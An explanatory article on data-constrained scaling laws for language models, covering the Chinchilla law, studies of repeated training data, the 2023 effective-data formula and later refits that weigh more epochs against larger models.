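# Data-constrained scaling laws and the value of repeated training data

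## Why models were trained on each text once, and the early evidence on repetition

Data-constrained scaling laws are formulas that predict how well a language model will perform when its developers have enough computing power to train it on more new text than they have. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model estimates which token comes next at each point. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, N, and its quality by its held-out loss, the average error in predicting text kept out of training, where lower is better.

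An epoch is one full pass over the training set. A model that makes one pass over U unique tokens and then R more processes D = U(1 + R) training tokens. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) this takes, roughly 6ND for a model with N parameters. A repeated token therefore takes as much compute as a new one, but it was unclear how much of a new token's benefit it brings. The best-known answer comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), which found that training for about four epochs is nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text. Until then, most developers of large models had avoided the question by using each text once.

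### The Chinchilla law

The standard account of how much text a model needs comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. The third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The five constants are fitted, and the first published values were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and traced the error to rounding and to a fitting procedure that had stopped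 too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

Hoffmann's team tested the law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that run, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or about 1.97. The last two terms, which shrink as the model and the data grow, are almost equal, so model and data have to grow together. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would remove only the middle term, lowering the loss to 1.89, while unlimited text for the same model would remove only the last term, lowering it to 1.90.

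The exact balance can be found by fixing the compute, replacing D with C/(6N), and setting the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero. This gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Because α and β are nearly equal, both exponents are close to one half, and a hundredfold increase in compute calls for a model ten times larger and ten times as much text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) extends the derivation to show that the ratio D/N then barely changes with compute. It stays at around 20 tokens per parameter, and Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens.

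That ratio minimises only the loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many later developers deliberately use far more text per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula described the original runs well but predicted larger runs less accurately the further they lay beyond the compute range used to fit it.

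The formula contains D but not U, so it counts a token the same on its tenth appearance as on its first. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the last term for data that the model sees only once, described their scaling runs as covering less than one epoch, and left the multi-epoch case to future work. However, their data table shows that over its 1.4 trillion training tokens, Chinchilla went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and through MassiveWeb, its main web source, 1.24 times.

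### How one epoch became the norm

Training on each text once was a recent practice. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) lists the first GPT model as having gone through its data about 100 times and Google's BERT about 40 times, and argues that this repetition wasted compute. Its main experiment compared two 65,000-step runs of a model with 45 million parameters, one going over 45 million tokens ten times and the other over 450 million tokens once. The run on fresh text reached the other's best loss after 20,000 steps, a speedup of 3.3 times. For a model with 18 million parameters, the speedup was 1.9 times. When only the first five epochs were counted, the speedup was smaller in every case, between 1.5 and 2.6 times.

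A model that never sees the same passage twice is in effect training on fresh samples from the whole distribution of text, so it has no particular set of passages to overfit (learn so closely that its loss on held-out text rises). Dropout, which hinders memorisation by switching off random parts of the model during training, only slowed the single-epoch runs.

The advice to train for one epoch assumes that text is easy to get and compute is scarce. That was a fair assumption in 2019 because, as Komatsuzaki pointed out, OpenAI could have enlarged GPT-2's web corpus just by sampling pages differently. The experiment was also a harsh test of repetition, since its small corpus held only one unique token per parameter, and it did not address what to do when more text is unavailable. The advice spread anyway, and in 2022 *GPT-NeoX-20B* described one epoch as standard practice for models of this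 kind.

### Duplicates and repeated subsets

Even in a single pass over a web corpus, a model sees some text repeatedly, because the web contains many duplicates. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four common datasets for duplicates. Near-copies made up 3% of the documents in C4, a cleaned crawl of the web, and almost 14% of those in the news collection RealNews. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared more than 60,000 times in C4.

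They then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. After one epoch, when the model trained on the original generated text without a prompt, 1.9% of its tokens belonged to long passages copied word for word from the training data, compared with less than 0.2% for the other two models. The models trained on deduplicated data had no worse held-out loss overall, and lower loss on some test sets, although they had trained on less text.

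This is good evidence against accidental duplicates, which are concentrated in a few boilerplate passages, but much weaker evidence against deliberately repeating a clean corpus. Lee and colleagues trained all these models for about two epochs, and the second pass over the deduplicated text raised copying only slightly, to between 0.17% and 0.26%. They did not compare the benefit of that second pass with the benefit of training on new text.

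A year later, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) published the result that most damaged repetition's reputation, in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main series, 90% of those tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small subset repeated many times. They varied the size of the subset and hence the number of repeats. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was a subset of 0.1% of the data shown 100 times, which made the model perform like one about half its size.

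Repeating a larger subset a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny one thousands of times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage peaks where the subset is small enough to memorise but large enough that memorising it uses much of the model's capacity. Rough arithmetic shows why training would favour memorisation even then. A model of 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 per token, a model half that size has a loss of about 2.2, and memorised text has a loss of zero. If the larger model used half its capacity to memorise the repeated tenth of its training data, its average training loss would be 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly better than 2.0, but its loss on other text would rise to about 2.2. This explanation remains a hypothesis, but it fits the measurements, in which damage peaked about where the loss on the repeated subset approached zero.

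Repetition also harmed some skills more than others. With 3% repeated data at the most harmful frequency, overall loss matched that of a model at most 15% smaller, but the ability to continue a passage copied out several times in the prompt fell to the level of a model a third of the size. This copying is a general skill that works on any text, so its decline suggests that memorisation had displaced generalisation.

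Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated from their results to predict that as few as two repeats would cause significant harm in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They noted that this prediction assumed a fixed training length of 100 billion tokens, and that longer training would probably reduce the effect. They did not study a corpus in which every text is repeated equally often.

### Repeating the whole corpus

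Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) trained Galactica, Meta's family of models for science, on repeated data. They had assembled a curated corpus of 106 billion tokens, 83% of it from scientific papers, and did not want to dilute it with ordinary web text. Instead, they trained for 450 billion tokens, or about 4.25 epochs. Held-out loss kept falling through four epochs at every size from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. Only the largest model began to overfit, at the start of the fifth epoch, and the team stopped training it there. Its scores on 57 mostly non-scientific tasks showed no sign of overfitting.

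Taylor and colleagues called the result unexpected given the work on repeated subsets, and guessed that the quality of the corpus or the nature of scientific text might explain it. But as Muennighoff and colleagues later pointed out, no Galactica model was trained on an equal quantity of fresh text, so the falling curve cannot show how much better fresh text would have done. The curve probably also overstates the benefit of the later epochs, because Galactica's learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, declined over the whole run. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that the loss partway through such a schedule is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned to stop at that point.

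Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, made the missing comparison between fresh and repeated text. They trained T5, which learns to fill in masked words, for the same total number of tokens on three corpora drawn from C4. One had about 34 billion tokens, each used once, another had 537 million used 64 times, and the smallest had 134 million used 256 times. The base-size model filled in masked words with 64.6% accuracy when trained on fresh text and 61.7% when trained on the smallest corpus. After further training on a question-answering test, the two versions scored 90.0 and 88.1, respectively.

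Larger models overfitted more. Xue and colleagues tested whether this was due to parameter count or compute by changing one while holding the other roughly constant. Repetition did less harm to a model that reused its layers, and so had half the parameters for the same compute, and more harm to a model with twice the parameters for similar compute. Extra compute at a constant parameter count made no clear difference. They also tested the guess about data quality in the Galactica paper by repeating a sample of Wikipedia, and found that this did about as much damage as repeating C4.

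Dropout raised the 256-epoch model's accuracy from 61.7% to 62.9% but lowered that of the model trained on fresh text from 64.5% to 63.6%, consistent with Komatsuzaki's finding that dropout hurts when data is plentiful. Xue and colleagues noted that Galactica, unlike most large models, was trained with dropout, and thought this was a more likely reason for its success than the quality of its text. At around 3 billion parameters, the usual dropout rate of 0.1 no longer prevented performance from declining late in training, and rates of 0.2 or 0.3 worked best.

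Hardly anyone would train a large model for 256 epochs, and Xue and colleagues expected a smaller gap in a more typical case, such as a trillion tokens read ten times. Their finding on model size also has two possible explanations. Every model had the same small corpus, so the larger models had less unique text per parameter, and either their size or this shortage of text could be the cause. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) varied model size and the amount of unique text separately and found that repetition does more harm when the model is larger and also when the corpus is smaller.

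### Why the results seem to conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in which tokens were repeated. In the worst case that Hernandez and colleagues found, 100 billion training tokens came from about 90.1 billion unique ones, an average of only 1.1 passes, far fewer than Galactica's. But all the repetition fell on 100 million tokens, a set small enough for the model to memorise and repeated often enough that doing so would reduce the training loss. An epoch count for the whole corpus does not show this concentration, and a finding about repeated subsets does not carry over to a corpus repeated evenly.

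The remaining difference between these results is mostly due to the baseline used for the repeated run. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, distinguish two baselines: a single epoch on the same unique text, which uses less compute, and a single epoch on as many fresh tokens as the repeated run processed, which uses equal compute. Galactica's falling loss curve is the first kind of comparison. Komatsuzaki, Hernandez's team and Xue's team all used the second.

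The same run can pass one test and fail the other. Take a model with 59 million parameters and a corpus of 1 billion unique tokens, read four times (R = 3). In a setting of this size Chai and Xiong measured the average repeated token as worth 0.81 of a fresh one. The 3 billion repeated tokens then do the work of 2.43 billion fresh ones, and the model ends up where 3.43 billion fresh tokens would have put it. Feeding these amounts into the Chinchilla law, with the coefficients of Besiroglu and colleagues, gives approximate losses:

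| Run | Unique tokens | Epochs | Compute (FLOPs) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small corpus, read once | 1 billion | 1 | 3.5 × 10^17 | 3.84 |
| Small corpus, read four times | 1 billion | 4 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 3.45 |
| Large corpus, read once | 4 billion | 1 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 3.41 |

The numbers are only illustrative, since the formula and the value of 0.81 come from different models and datasets. Repetition lowers the loss by 0.39 compared with the first row. Spending the same compute on new text, as in the third row, would have lowered it by a further 0.04. A developer who has only the billion tokens should keep training on them. One who can collect another 3 billion has to decide whether the further reduction of 0.04 justifies collecting them.

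## What four, sixteen or forty epochs are worth: the 2023 experiments and formula

Choosing between more passes and more text requires knowing roughly how fast a repeated token loses value. To estimate this, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. The models used GPT-2's architecture and tokenizer. The researchers trained them on C4, with a second set of runs on OSCAR, a noisier web corpus, to test whether the results depended on the dataset.

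### The fixed-compute runs

The main evidence on repetition comes from three groups of eight training runs on C4. Within a group, every model had the same number of parameters and processed the same number of tokens, so compute was equal and only the share of unique text differed. The largest models had 8.7 billion parameters and processed 178 billion tokens each. One trained entirely on unique tokens, another made two passes over 88 billion tokens, and so on down to a model that made 44 passes over 4 billion. The other groups had 2.8 billion parameters and 55 billion training tokens, and 4.2 billion parameters and 84 billion training tokens.

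Each smaller corpus was a subset of the larger ones, so differences in content should matter little. The team always repeated the whole corpus and reshuffled it after each epoch, whereas Hernandez and colleagues had repeated a small part of theirs. The learning rate fell tenfold over each run, so every final loss comes from a completed schedule, unlike the points on Galactica's loss curve.

The team measured the final loss on 210 million held-out tokens. Training loss would have been misleading because it was lowest for the models with the least unique text, which overfitted to it.

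Muennighoff and colleagues trained all their models with a dropout rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.1, which limits overfitting by pulling parameters towards zero. Xue and colleagues had found that dropout reduces the harm from repetition, so a developer who trains without it may get less from later epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that the returns may depend heavily on such settings, most of which they held fixed. For example, they expect the returns to diminish sooner with a higher learning rate.

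### Loss and task scores

Models with less unique text had higher held-out loss, but the difference was tiny over the first few epochs. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion unique tokens. When a model was trained for 44 epochs, its loss began to rise midway through training.

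The team also tested the models on 19 language tasks, such as answering questions and summarising articles. They rescaled the scores so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. The averages for the models trained on C4 were:

| Epochs | 2.8 billion parameters | 4.2 billion parameters | 8.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 26.3 |
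| 4 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| 7 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 23.5 |
| 14 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| 44 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 18.3 |

Models of every size showed no loss of ability at four epochs and a large loss at 44. The average scores are too noisy to be a good measure of smaller changes. For example, the score for the 8.7-billion-parameter models dropped by 3.3 points between four and seven epochs, but about two thirds of that drop came from a single test with 56 questions. Other tasks were so hard for these models that scores stayed near zero regardless of the number of epochs.

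HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, gives more consistent results. It has thousands of questions, and scores varied little between models trained from different random starting points. The 2.8-billion-parameter models scored 24.7 after one epoch, 24.3 after four, 22.8 after 14 and 16.7 after 44. This agrees with the loss measurements, in which models trained for four epochs did only slightly worse than those trained on fresh text, and models trained for 14 did noticeably worse.

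Loss followed the same pattern on OSCAR. Task scores there were mixed at four epochs, falling from 19.4 to 18.2 for the smallest of the three model sizes and rising from 23.1 to 23.7 for the largest.

Galactica's developers stopped training it when its held-out loss rose at the start of the fifth epoch. In the OSCAR runs, Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar jumps as some of their own models entered a new epoch, including an 8.7-billion-parameter model at the start of its third and fourth. The jumps were temporary, and the loss then kept falling through the seventh epoch. The researchers suspect that Galactica, too, would have improved with more training.

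When text is very scarce, far more than four epochs can be worthwhile. The team trained 93 models on 100 million unique tokens, roughly what remains of OSCAR's Basque or Slovenian text after filtering. A model with 7 million parameters, about the size that the Chinchilla law recommends for one pass over that much text, had a loss of 8.10. The best model, with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs, reached 3.72. Part of this gain probably comes from the additional parameter updates rather than from rereading as such. At the team's batch size of 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, one pass over 100 million tokens allows only about 190 updates, which is very little training.

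### Deriving the effective-data formula

To predict results for other numbers of epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the Chinchilla law with effective data, D', the amount of fresh text that would do the same work as the repeated text. They assumed that each pass over the corpus is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before it. If the first pass is worth U tokens, then R repetitions bring the total to a geometric series:

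D' = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R · U

The terms after the first add up to U · ((1 − δ)/δ) · (1 − (1 − δ)^R). As R grows, the last factor approaches 1, so all possible repetitions together can never be worth more than (1 − δ)/δ times the corpus. The team named this limit R*, the decay constant:

D' = U + U · R* · (1 − (1 − δ)^R)

If δ is small, 1 − δ is close to e^(−δ), and δ is close to 1/R*. Substituting both gives the published formula:

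D' = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

When the number of repetitions is small, e^(−R/R*) is close to 1 − R/R*. D' is then about U(1 + R), the total number of training tokens, so repeated text is nearly as useful as new text. As the number of repetitions grows, D' levels off at U(1 + R*).

The best fit to the experiments was R* = 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. (The main text of the paper gives the fraction lost per repetition as 1 − 1/R*, but according to the derivation that is the fraction kept.) With this constant, the formula gives the following values:

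| Epochs | Effective data as a multiple of U | Average value of a repeated token | Value of the next repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 6.62 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns give the value of a repeated token relative to a fresh one, which has a value of 1. The average over all repetitions so far shows whether a whole run was a good use of compute. Whether to keep repeating the data depends on the value of the next repeated token, e^(−R/R*).

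Muennighoff and colleagues call R* roughly the "half-life" of repeated data, and *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the same term. The term is loose, because the value of the next repeated token falls to half that of a fresh one after R* · ln 2, or about 10.7 repetitions. After R* repetitions, it has fallen to 1/e, or 37%, and the repeated tokens up to that point have been worth 63% of fresh ones on average.

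In the main figure of the journal version by Muennighoff and colleagues, the label "At 40 epochs, repeating is worthless" is true only of further epochs. According to the formula, the first 39 repetitions are worth as much as 14.2 fresh corpora of the same size, while unlimited further repetition would add the equivalent of only 1.2 more. For the 12-billion-token corpus in that figure, those further epochs would lower the data term of the predicted loss by about 0.004.

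### Excess parameters and the complete formula

Muennighoff and colleagues gave parameters, as well as repeated data, a declining value in their formula. They did this because the Chinchilla law predicts that going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the corpus has a billion tokens or a single token, which cannot be right.

They first calculate U_N, the number of parameters that the Chinchilla law recommends for one pass over the unique text. With their coefficients, this is 0.051 · U, or about one parameter for every 20 tokens. R_N = N/U_N − 1 then measures how far the model exceeds that size, and the number of effective parameters is:

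N' = U_N + U_N · R_N* · (1 − e^(−R_N/R_N*))

If the model is no larger than recommended, N' is simply N. The fitted constant R_N* is 5.3, so excess parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens. The team's advice to favour more epochs over larger models follows from this difference. The complete formula, with coefficients for C4, is:

L = 1.87 + 521/N'^0.353 + 1488/D'^0.353

Applying it to the largest fixed-compute runs, with unrounded coefficients, shows where the predicted cost of repetition comes from:

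| | One epoch of 178 billion tokens | Four epochs of 44.5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Effective parameters, N' | 8.67 billion | 7.24 billion |
| Effective data, D' | 178 billion | 166 billion |
| Parameter term | 0.163 | 0.174 |
| Data term | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Predicted loss | 2.192 | 2.207 |

The predicted increase is 0.015, or about 0.7%, reasonably close to the measured 0.5%. Almost three quarters of the predicted increase comes from the parameter term, even though both models are the same size. A corpus of 44.5 billion tokens supports only about 2.3 billion parameters by the Chinchilla ratio, so the formula treats the remaining 6.4 billion as excess.

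The multiples of U given earlier therefore understate the harm from repetition. The complete formula predicts that this model would reach the same loss after a single epoch on about 139 billion fresh tokens, which is 3.1 times the repeated corpus rather than 3.73 times. The measured gap of 0.5% corresponds to about 148 billion, or 3.3 times. By that measure, the average repeated token was worth roughly three quarters of a fresh one, a little less than the 0.81 that Chai and Xiong found with a much smaller model.

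### How well the formula fits

Muennighoff and colleagues fitted only the two decay constants to their own experiments, using 182 runs of 1 to 500 epochs. They took the other coefficients from a separate fit to 54 of the C4 runs that Hoffmann and colleagues had published. They also tried several variants of the formula on the same 182 runs. R² is the share of the variation in loss that a variant explains:

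| What loses value | Decay constant for data, R* | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the Chinchilla law) | None | 0.14 |
| Excess parameters only | None | 0.17 |
| Repeated data only | 2.9 | 0.74 |
| Both (the published formula) | 15.4 | 0.78 |
| Both, with the exact geometric series | About 95 | 0.81 |

The last value of R* follows from the fitted δ of 0.0104. The exact series fits slightly better than the published formula, but the team preferred the formula because it is simpler and easier to interpret.

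The formula clearly has to account for repetition, since the unmodified Chinchilla law explains very little of the variation. But three variants with similar accuracy give very different decay constants. Their estimates are much closer for a few epochs than for many. Four epochs are worth 2.9, 3.7 or 3.9 times the unique corpus, while the ceiling on effective data is 3.9, 16.4 or about 96 times the unique corpus. The decay constant of 15 is therefore meaningful only together with the corresponding constant for parameters, and it is weak evidence of where the benefit of repetition ends.

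The design of the fixed-compute runs helps to explain this uncertainty. The team chose each model size to suit the total number of training tokens, so repetitions and excess parameters increase together when the unique text shrinks. At four epochs, R is 3 and R_N is 2.8. These runs alone cannot show which of the two raised the loss. Separating their effects requires the runs that varied model size and epochs independently, which used corpora of 100 million to 1.5 billion tokens.

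The formula also cannot describe a run in which repetition does harm, because it allows the loss to level off but never to rise. The team therefore removed most of the runs in which extra epochs or parameters had made the loss worse. Some of these showed double descent, in which the loss gets worse and then improves again with longer training. In models with 14 million to 83 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, the loss was higher at 200 epochs than in shorter runs but lower again in longer ones. The team could not identify every such case, because for some corpus sizes they had trained only one model. The cases that remained added noise to the fit.

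Muennighoff and colleagues defend the omission on the practical grounds that a developer can stop training before the loss rises or choose a smaller model. They also tried a formula that allows the loss to rise and fitted it to 296 runs, but it predicted that the returns from repetition would diminish much more slowly than they did.

The omission matters most for the claims about 16 and 40 epochs. None of the fixed-compute runs trained for either number of epochs. The nearest trained for 14 and 44, and the formula greatly underestimates the final loss at 44. Direct measurements at three model sizes support the claim that four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text, but the values for 16 and 40 epochs in large models are extrapolations.

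The formula predicts changes in loss better than the loss itself. For an 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 25 billion tokens about seven times, it predicts a loss of 2.23, but the measured loss was 2.376. When the team plotted predictions against results for the fixed-compute runs, they shifted each predicted curve to match the measured loss of the single-epoch run.

The borrowed coefficients are a likely cause. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, they explain only 71% of the variation among the 29 single-epoch runs, which repeat no data. Refitting them to those runs raises the figure to 99%. It also raises the constant for excess parameters from 5.3 to 3,294, so that excess parameters lose almost no value. The parameter term's large share in the worked example may therefore reflect the choice of coefficients more than any real effect of model size.

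## When repetition hurts, and how to divide compute between size and epochs

A developer who has run out of new text can use extra compute for more epochs or a larger model. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended doing both, but increasing epochs slightly faster than parameters. At first, repeated tokens and excess parameters both keep nearly all their value, and the best run increases them in equal proportion. But in the team's formula, excess parameters lose value sooner, and after that another pass over the data helps more than a larger model.

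### The evidence for smaller models and more epochs

In the experiments with small corpora, the lowest loss also came from putting more of the extra compute into epochs than into parameters. On 100 million unique tokens, a model with 146 million parameters, about 20 times the size that the Chinchilla law recommends for one pass, did best after 59 epochs. Two further grids, on 400 million and 1.5 billion tokens, showed the same pattern.

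The team then tested the advice at a larger scale, with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOPs. For that much compute, the Chinchilla law gives a model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for about seven epochs. The data-constrained formula gives 27% fewer parameters, or about 6.3 billion, and nearly ten epochs. The smaller model reached the lower loss and also takes less compute to run.

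By the same reasoning, Muennighoff and colleagues argued that Galactica's largest model, with 120 billion parameters and 4.25 epochs, should have had 40 billion parameters and 12.75 epochs. Nobody trained the smaller model. The formula's constants come from ordinary web text rather than scientific papers, and the team doubted that these exact numbers were optimal.

### A penalty that lets the loss rise

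In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, published in May 2026, Justin Lovelace and colleagues at Cornell University gave the opposite advice: beyond a certain amount of compute, train a larger model for fewer epochs. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs and measured how far the loss of each repeated run lay above the law's prediction for the same number of fresh tokens. The gap widened with each repetition, and it was wider for larger models and smaller corpora. Their simplest formula for it adds one term to the Chinchilla law:

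L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

Repeated tokens count in full in the data term, and the last term charges separately for overfitting. The data term shrinks ever more slowly as epochs accumulate, while the penalty grows by the same amount each time, so the loss must eventually rise. With the fitted coefficients (P is 0.023), a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens gives:

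| Epochs | Data term | Penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.03 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 3.36 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 3.27 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 3.30 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 3.36 |

This formula explains 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated FineWeb runs, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula refitted to the same runs. The gap is smaller on the 2023 team's own C4 runs of up to 64 epochs, where the new formula explains 94% and the 2023 formula explains 87%.

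The advice on allocation comes from a more detailed version with four fitted constants, in which the penalty is proportional to R^1.68 and N^1.35. Doubling the repetitions therefore costs more than doubling the parameters, although both take about the same compute. Lovelace and colleagues tested it by training the model that each formula recommended for 500 million unique tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better:

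| Formula | Choice for 10^19 FLOPs | Perplexity | Choice for 2 × 10^19 FLOPs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law | 390 million parameters, 8 epochs | 18.95 | 700 million, 10 epochs | 20.44 |
| 2023 formula | 550 million, 6 epochs | 18.65 | 950 million, 7 epochs | 19.34 |
| Four-constant penalty | 700 million, 5 epochs | 18.48 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs | 17.73 |

The models that followed the first two formulas got worse when compute doubled, which is direct evidence that repetition can do harm and not merely stop helping. The test is less direct evidence against the 2023 advice, because the 2023 formula chose larger models than the Chinchilla law did. Fitting the 2023 formula to the FineWeb runs gives a constant for excess parameters so large that they lose no value, which removes the reason for preferring small models.

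Enlarging the model also has limits. In a later test with 3 × 10^19 FLOPs and the same 500 million tokens, the optimum under the new formula was 5 billion parameters and two epochs. That model's perplexity was 18.16, worse than the 17.73 that the 2.2-billion-parameter model had reached with a third less compute. The formula was fitted to models of at most 1 billion parameters, and it seems to overestimate the benefit of much larger ones.

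### What remains of the 25-billion-token test

Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the coefficients that the 2023 team took from Hoffmann's runs. In their refit, excess parameters lose almost no value. For 25 billion unique tokens, the refitted 2023 formula recommends a larger model than the Chinchilla law does, while the original formula recommended a smaller one.

This recalculation involved no new training, and the smaller model still did better in the 2023 test, but the refit suggests a different reason. With coefficients that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the C4 runs, the Chinchilla law puts the best size for that compute at about 5.5 billion parameters, even if every token were new. Allowing for the declining value of repeated tokens raises this to about 6.7 billion. The smaller model had 6.3 billion parameters and the larger one 8.7 billion. The borrowed coefficients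 had probably made the larger model too big for any text, fresh or repeated. If so, the test shows that 8.7 billion parameters was too many, but not that repetition calls for smaller models. A third run with about 5 billion parameters would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The refits also changed the decay constant for repeated data, R*:

| Runs | Weight decay | R*, if only repeated data loses value | R*, if excess parameters do too |
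|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 0.1 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| FineWeb | 1.0 | 14.0 | 14.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset | 0.1 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| C4 runs from 2023, base law refitted | 0.1 | 23.8 | 38.7 |

The published value of 15 is thus one estimate in a range from about 7 to 39. The choice of value makes little difference for short runs, since four epochs are worth between 3.5 and 3.9 times the unique corpus, but sixteen epochs are worth from about 7.5 to 13.4 times. The FineWeb values with ordinary weight decay also fit their data poorly, because the formula cannot represent a rising loss.

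### Why larger models sometimes tolerate fewer epochs

Chai and Xiong (September 2026) measured the value of repeated tokens directly, without having to choose a formula. At each of five model sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, they trained models for one epoch on different amounts of text. They could then look up how much fresh text gave the same loss as a run with repeated text.

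A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Later epochs were worth less, by an amount that depended on the number of training tokens per parameter, D/N. Over eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth nothing at 5 tokens per parameter but about 0.65 of a fresh one at 300. Chai and Xiong define a critical epoch count, at which the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one, and find that it is roughly 2.7 · (D/N)^0.24. The measured values are about four to five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter and ten to twelve at 300. Under the 2023 formula, this point is about 25 epochs for every model. Part of the difference may arise because Chai and Xiong used neither weight decay nor dropout.

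They also compared each repeated run with a run on the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss was almost proportional to R · N/U, the quantity in the simple penalty above. Two teams using different corpora and optimisers therefore found nearly the same expression, which makes it more credible than either fit alone.

The expression also explains why studies disagree about model size. The best number of epochs falls as models get larger only if the corpus does not grow with the model. Xue's team found that repetition hurts larger models more, but they trained all their models on the same small corpus. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 15.3 at 127 million parameters to 3.6 at 2 billion. When they instead gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 on web text for sizes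 from 23 million to 1.2 billion.

Theory also suggests that the tolerable number of epochs grows with the size of the corpus. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* by analysing the reuse of data in linear regression, a far simpler problem than language modelling. The 2023 formula does not allow for this effect, because its R* is the same for a corpus of any size.

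Chai and Xiong recommend increasing both parameters and epochs roughly with the square root of compute. For 500 million unique tokens, their fitted loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, which takes 2.6 × 10^18 FLOPs. Within the range of sizes they studied, using more compute than this makes the loss worse. They expect any further gains to come from models larger than those in their grid. Their result is compatible with the advice to train larger models for fewer epochs, because the Cornell test on the same amount of text used up to eight times as much compute.

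Up to that minimum, a poor choice does little harm. A developer who treated repeated tokens as fresh would pick a model up to a fifth too small and raise the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte of text, a difference too small for the experiments to detect reliably. The dispute over allocation matters mainly to developers with far more compute than they can use on their text.

For a given number of epochs, the loss also depends on how the repeats are arranged. Training on each portion of the corpus several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Code, which is more predictable than prose, could also be repeated for fewer epochs before repetition hurt.

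### How the training recipe moves the limit

The penalty for repetition depends heavily on weight decay. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70% in the Cornell experiments. Strong weight decay also makes a single epoch less effective, so it helps only when compute is plentiful relative to text. With 250 million unique tokens, the formula predicted that strong weight decay would become the better choice at about 3 × 10^18 FLOPs. At three times that budget, the recommended model with weak weight decay had 3 billion parameters, trained for two epochs and reached a perplexity of 23.13. With strong weight decay, the recommended model had 1 billion parameters, trained for six epochs and reached 20.34. The best division of compute between size and epochs therefore depends partly on weight decay.

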